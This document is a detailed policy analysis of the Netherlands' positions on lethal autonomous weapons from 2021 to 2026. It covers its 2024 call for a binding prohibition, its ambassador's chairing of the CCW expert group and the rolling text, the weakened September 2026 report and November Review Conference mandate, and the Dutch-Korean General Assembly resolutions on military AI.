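The clearest substantive change since 2021 is the Dutch request for a treaty. In December of that year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2021), defence minister Henk Kamp still considered existing law sufficient for the time being. He saw little point in arguing for new instruments while states disagreed about key concepts such as meaningful human control. In 2024 the Dutch government acknowledged that states still had no agreed definition, but it no longer treated this as a reason to wait. It wrote that states must prohibit unlawful autonomous weapons "through a legally binding instrument", preferably a new CCW protocol, which the ministers' 2022 letter had mentioned only as an example.

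"Preferably" allows for a treaty elsewhere, but the government gave no sign of wanting one. It repeated that all relevant actors take part in the CCW. In their April 2023 answers, as recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the ministers added that negotiations outside the CCW had only limited support and confirmed that the Netherlands had co-signed the 70-state statement of 2022.

Hoekstra had also said in the October 2022 debate that a ban would only make sense if almost every state supported it and compliance could be verified in practice. The 2024 submission refers to effective implementation and enforcement but proposes no method of verification.

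For autonomous weapons outside the prohibition, the government wrote that they "require further regulation", without specifying whether the rules should be binding. AIV/CAVV had suggested putting both the ban and the rules into a protocol, and the ministers had mentioned a protocol as an example for both. The government gave no reason for the difference. It may have thought that measures which vary by weapon and context are hard to fix in a treaty, or it may have drafted the sentence loosely.

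Whether the regulations are binding matters because they would cover the Goalkeeper, the Harpy and probably most other autonomous weapons now in use. If only the prohibitions were binding, the treaty would mainly prohibit weapons that are already unlawful under IHL. States would still have to follow IHL when using other autonomous weapons, but they would have no new binding obligation about how much control to keep.

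### The dispute over weapons that target people

The Dutch list contains no general ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC, Amnesty International and several states support such a ban. The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches a general target profile, which is unlikely to capture all the signs that a person is surrendering, wounded or otherwise protected. The ICRC also considers it ethically unacceptable for a machine process to kill a human being, because this undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person targeted.

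The submission does not give the Netherlands' reason for leaving it out, but Hoekstra had given one in the October 2022 debate. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party, also speaking for Labour, cited the Red Cross's view that people must never be targets of these weapons. Hoekstra disagreed because he wanted to follow the law of war, which distinguishes combatants from non-combatants and requires proportionality. AIV/CAVV had taken the same position in 2021, arguing that in some scenarios the risk to civilians would be minimal.

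That argument works for civilians, whom a commander may be able to keep out of an area, but less well for soldiers who surrender or are wounded, because they are found wherever there are soldiers to attack. Van Dijk also raised this problem, saying that the Dutch committee that reviews new weapons had found that autonomous weapons could not tell able soldiers from incapacitated ones. Ollongren confirmed that the committee had described the risks and said that the Netherlands did not have such systems.

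The Dutch proposals could still rule out many weapons aimed at people, either because their effects are unpredictable or through limits on target types. But this would depend on the weapon and the circumstances, whereas the ICRC wants a rule that applies in all circumstances. An appeal to the law of war also does not answer the ICRC's ethical objection, which would stand even if a machine could recognise surrender perfectly. The government wrote that the international discussion should focus primarily on international law, but it also identified ethical and other risks.

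### The Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026

The Secretary-General's report, A/79/88, covers the views of 73 UN member states, including 14 EU members represented only by the EU's joint reply. It summarises these views without naming states, using terms such as "many" and "several". Many states supported the two-tier approach, as the Netherlands did, and several supported a CCW protocol. The Dutch position was therefore well within the mainstream, though more demanding than that of several other states, which considered existing law sufficient.

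Secretary-General António Guterres went further in his own conclusions, repeating his call for a binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and would regulate all others. He also called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed".

The Netherlands agreed with Secretary-General Guterres on a binding prohibition, but it did not clearly support binding regulations and did not share his position on targeting people. It also set no deadline. The new Geneva talks have a target of 2028, two years later than Guterres wanted.

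### The 2025 submission on military AI

A year later, the government sent the Secretary-General its views on military AI in general, in response to resolution 79/239. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *National contribution to SG report* (2025) has only a short passage on autonomous weapons, where the government again called the two discussions complementary. The government did not repeat its request for a prohibition or a CCW protocol, but the paper covered a wider subject, so the omission is not evidence that it had dropped either. Whether the Netherlands made a submission on autonomous weapons in 2026 is unconfirmed.

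The 2025 paper shows more of the government's thinking on control. One of its headings reads "More human control does not ensure more responsible AI". The government argued that the right degree could range from direct human control to higher levels of autonomy, and that states must decide this case by case. In 2024 it had listed the weapon, its surroundings and its user as factors, which are mostly reasons to adjust control so that an attack stays lawful. In 2025 it also considered the military drawbacks of control, by listing the effect of control on a system's ability to operate autonomously in hostile environments.

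The government also wanted international governance of military AI to be flexible and not to hamper states' ability to innovate within existing legal obligations. The same preference could be a reason to keep the regulations on autonomous weapons outside a treaty, but the government did not make that connection.

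## What the Netherlands did as chair in Geneva and as author of the military AI resolutions

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, finished his first session as chair of the GGE seven weeks before the Netherlands sent the Secretary-General its views on autonomous weapons. He remained chair until the group completed its work in September 2026. As chair, he spoke sometimes for the Dutch government and sometimes for the group, and he usually made clear which. During the same period, the Netherlands also promoted its own resolutions in New York on the wider subject of military AI.

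### How the chair drafted the rolling text

The CCW's parties asked the GGE for elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. The group had to report to the Review Conference of November 2026, and preferably finish before the end of 2025. Earlier mandates had required agreement on a report every year. The new mandate did not, which left more time for substance, as In den Bosch pointed out in *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*.

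Before the session of March 2024, and before drafting a text, the chair asked delegations for written answers on what counts as an autonomous weapon, how IHL applies (including the role of human control), and how to reduce risks. In the discussion, some states insisted on a precise definition, others were content with a general characterisation, and a few thought the group needed neither. States also disagreed about whether existing IHL was enough.

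In den Bosch put forward the rolling text at the second session, in August 2024, as a synthesis of states' proposals. He later told the General Assembly's consultations that it was his "best guess" at the elements of a future instrument (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). He revised it after the formal sessions, and delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland helped him sound out other governments. By May 2025 it had five parts: a working characterisation of the weapons, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability.

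The rolling text is poor evidence of what the Netherlands itself wanted, because the chair was looking for wording that all parties would accept, and any of them could refuse what he proposed. Writing the draft still gave him some influence, since other states had to argue against the wording he had chosen.

### The clause on human judgment and control

In the May 2025 version, In den Bosch proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He explained that most states thought the context determined how much judgement and control was needed. They had not agreed on whether a person must control the weapon directly, or on the minimum involvement required. He said that an operator who takes a device out of its box before use has "probably not" intervened.

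The chair's phrase is very close to the "certain level" of human judgment and control in the Dutch submission of 2024, and it leaves the minimum just as open. The example of the box also resembles the Dutch rule on "merely nominal" input. In den Bosch may have drawn on his government's thinking, or he and the government may both have drawn on ideas already common in Geneva.

The two texts differ more in their concrete measures. In the rolling text, In den Bosch included mechanisms that let a weapon destroy or deactivate itself, which the Dutch list lacks. He also included a measure to stop a weapon from modifying its mission parameters without human judgment and control. The Dutch government had gone further on this point by naming weapons that change their own task as candidates for prohibition.

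### Speaking as chair and speaking for the Netherlands

In den Bosch distinguished his two roles most clearly in October 2024, in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C* general statement to the First Committee. Speaking first "in my national capacity", he announced the resolution on military AI and said that rapid developments in AI required states to consider the appropriate level of regulation for autonomous weapons. He then reported on the GGE's progress "in my capacity as Chair".

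In a paper to the meeting of CCW parties the following month, the Kingdom of the Netherlands (2024) called the convention an "indispensable instrument" and the GGE a "concrete path" towards a shared understanding and possible regulation. As a national paper, it is direct evidence of Dutch support for the forum. The government did not state what kind of instrument it wanted. It had less opportunity to do so at the 2025 meeting, which lasted 31 minutes and at which delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

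The Netherlands spoke for itself, separately from its role as chair of the GGE, at the consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Reaching Critical Will's speaker list, shows In den Bosch as chair in a session of his own. It lists the Netherlands separately in the sessions on legal, humanitarian and technological considerations, but not in those on security and ethics. The content of the Netherlands' own statements is unconfirmed.

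In October 2025 it was harder to separate the chair's role from the national position. In den Bosch again began in his national capacity when he delivered the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* statement on conventional weapons. He recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" and called for clear, technology-agnostic measures where existing law does not suffice. But he then thanked the CCW's parties with the words "As Chair of the GGE, the Netherlands", as if the country held the post. His praise of the talks could have come from either the chair or the government, but the call for new measures was the government's.

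None of these written statements repeated the government's April 2024 request for a binding prohibition. The Netherlands may have held back because the chair was Dutch, but that does not fully explain the omission, since In den Bosch was already chair when the government made the request.

### The calls for negotiations, from 42 states to 76

The Netherlands did not join the 42 states that declared the rolling text ready for negotiation in a joint statement, which Brazil read out in Geneva in September 2025. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British group that wants a treaty, lists all 42.

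The list of signatories also helps to explain the sponsorship of the New York resolutions. Of the eleven NATO allies that stopped sponsoring them alongside the Netherlands in 2024, nine signed the Geneva statement, including Germany, Italy and Denmark. Those nine apparently did not object to negotiating, as long as it happened in the CCW. This makes neutrality a better explanation for the Netherlands' absence from the Geneva statement than for its absence from the sponsor lists. By signing, the Netherlands would have declared its own ambassador's draft ready while he was still asking others to improve it. But countries may have had other reasons not to sign, since Czechia and Hungary did not sign either and neither was chairing anything in the group.

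The count rose to 46 by the end of 2025 and to 76 by 4 September 2026, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Much of the increase came in March 2026, when the African parties made a group statement. Whether the Netherlands is among the 76 is unconfirmed.

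These states had endorsed versions of the text dated between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, when the last session began. The GGE adopted a weaker version at the end of that week.

### The text of September 2026

The GGE agreed on its report on Friday 4 September. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen announced the agreement the next day, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Netherlands described it as a significant breakthrough, although the text is not binding. Both outlets gave the number of countries as 128, which is the CCW's entire membership. Under the consensus rule, a party agrees by not objecting, so not all 128 governments necessarily argued for the text. By that Friday morning, 53 states had made national statements in the formal meetings.

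Delegates assessed the report the following week at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of the discussion. The United States welcomed the paragraphs on control and human judgment, as well as the characterisation of the weapons, which it said the group had long been unable to produce. Other delegates mentioned measures against bias and the principle that people remain accountable. France and Spain thought the report kept the two-tier approach, but Cuba regretted that it did not.

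Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Ireland said the chair's draft of 5 June had contained stronger elements, including the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, and to undergo new legal reviews after being modified. The table compares the Dutch submission with the drafts and the outcome, as delegates and observers described them.

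| Point | Dutch submission, 2024 | Rolling text before the last session | Agreed text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "A certain level of human judgment and control" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgment, exercised directly or indirectly |
| Weapons that change their own mission | Possible prohibition | No change without human judgment and control | Left out |
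| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Possible prohibition | Prohibition | Left out |
| Weapons that target people | No general ban | No general ban | No general ban |

The text that Dutch ambassador In den Bosch brought to agreement therefore no longer included two points that the Dutch government had named as possible prohibitions. This is probably the clearest sign that he acted as a chair rather than as a national negotiator. He told the delegates that the result was not what any of them would have preferred, which must include the Netherlands.

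The ICRC called the report a missed opportunity because it mostly restated general rules of IHL instead of guiding those who build and use the weapons. It still considered the report, together with the earlier drafts, a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. The GGE asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide, by consensus, how the work should continue, but it did not itself recommend negotiations.

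### The Review Conference of November 2026

For the next mandate, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 instead. By the middle of the conference week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

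The Netherlands' aims at the conference are unconfirmed. It was not one of the seven states, and it did not sign a paper on the options by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. At the September meeting, many of its allies described the mandate they wanted, but the Netherlands spoke only through In den Bosch, as outgoing chair. He also offered his support "in my national capacity", but gave no Dutch view on the mandate. The chair's neutrality is a weaker explanation for Dutch silence in November, because the GGE had by then finished the work he was chairing.

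The draft mandate became weaker during the week. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, described the closed talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By Thursday evening, he reports, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording as not agreed. A "protocol" later became an "instrument". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

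The parties have until 2028 to develop the instrument by consensus. They could still turn it into a binding protocol, but only by another consensus decision. The result is disappointing for Dutch policy but not final, since the new mandate neither promises nor rules out the binding prohibition the government had asked for. Associated Press reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

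### The resolutions on military AI

In New York, the Netherlands had been working with South Korea on responsible military AI, a subject it could promote without the restraint expected of a chair. The two countries held summits on it in 2023 and 2024, and 61 countries endorsed the outcome of the second. In den Bosch told the First Committee in October 2024 that it was time to bring the discussion to the UN. The resulting resolution, 79/239, affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, from design to use. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report on the technology's opportunities and risks, including the views of states and others.

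For the follow-up, resolution 80/58, the two countries proposed three days of informal exchanges in 2026. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* statement on other disarmament measures says the exchanges should be open to industry, academia and civil society as well as states. An unconfirmed count puts the vote on the resolution at 167 for and 5 against, with 5 abstentions. Whether the two countries brought a third resolution in 2026 is also unconfirmed.

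These texts differ from the Austrian ones in subject and purpose. Military AI includes software for logistics, planning and intelligence, most of which never selects a target. Some autonomous weapons, such as the Harpy, need little or no AI. A program that suggests targets to an officer would fall under the Dutch-Korean resolutions, but it is not an autonomous weapon if the officer makes a real decision. In their First Committee statements, Dutch delegates presented the resolutions as a way to exchange views and did not mention a treaty on military AI. The 2025 Austrian text pointed towards negotiations, and the 2026 text called on the CCW to begin them.

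In den Bosch's briefing as chair in May 2025 contains the fullest explanation of why the two tracks are complementary. He said that initiatives outside the GGE raised topics that the group did not discuss, or discussed in little detail, because it had a narrow mandate and few meeting days. He was talking about outside initiatives in general, including the consultations he was addressing, but the argument fits the Dutch-Korean resolutions well. Under this division of labour, states hold broad discussions in New York and work on possible rules in Geneva. The Netherlands could therefore promote a process in the General Assembly without accepting the Assembly as the place to write a treaty on autonomous weapons.

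### Geneva or New York

Campaigners for leaving the CCW argue that its consensus rule gives a veto to the states with the most to lose from new rules. Løvold (2026) noted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the convention's latest protocol dates from 2003. After the Review Conference, he concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. In the General Assembly, a majority could start negotiations despite Russian or American objections.

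In den Bosch argued in May 2025 for keeping the talks in Geneva because all the major military powers belong to the CCW. He said he would rather take extra time to reach a lasting consensus than accept "a relatively quick fix" with little support among those powers. He was speaking as chair, but the Dutch ministers had made the same argument in 2022. Some supporters of a treaty agreed with him about the forum. South Africa, for example, wanted a negotiating mandate in November but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW because this could deepen divisions.

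In an interview with Reuters, he also said that technology would overtake the talks if states delayed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). He warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Review Conference failed to agree. He had been blunter about another Geneva body, the Conference on Disarmament, when he gave the Netherlands' general statement in October 2025 (Kingdom of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C80*). The conference had produced no new agreement in 30 years, and he questioned whether it was still worth the resources. He urged states to stop trying to settle every issue before they start negotiating. The conference works by consensus, as the CCW does, but he did not extend his criticism to the CCW.

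The November result supports the critics on how consensus works. A majority of the CCW's parties had called for negotiations, but a few states kept even the word out of the mandate. The Dutch were right that the major powers would stay in the talks, and their participation led in September to the first shared characterisation of the weapons. But taking part did not make these powers willing to accept binding rules. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

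The General Assembly would not necessarily do better. The First Committee's resolution of October 2026 passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, but it was not a vote to move the talks to the Assembly, and some of the states that supported it might refuse to move them. A treaty negotiated in New York would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel all voted against the October resolution. Such a treaty could still set a standard for its members and put pressure on other states, as the landmine ban did without the major powers. But several European countries recently withdrew from that ban over the threat from Russia, which suggests that such a treaty can lose members when they fear a neighbour that never joined.

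If Russia and the United States still refuse to be bound in 2028, the Dutch government will have to choose between a treaty without them and a non-binding agreement with them.
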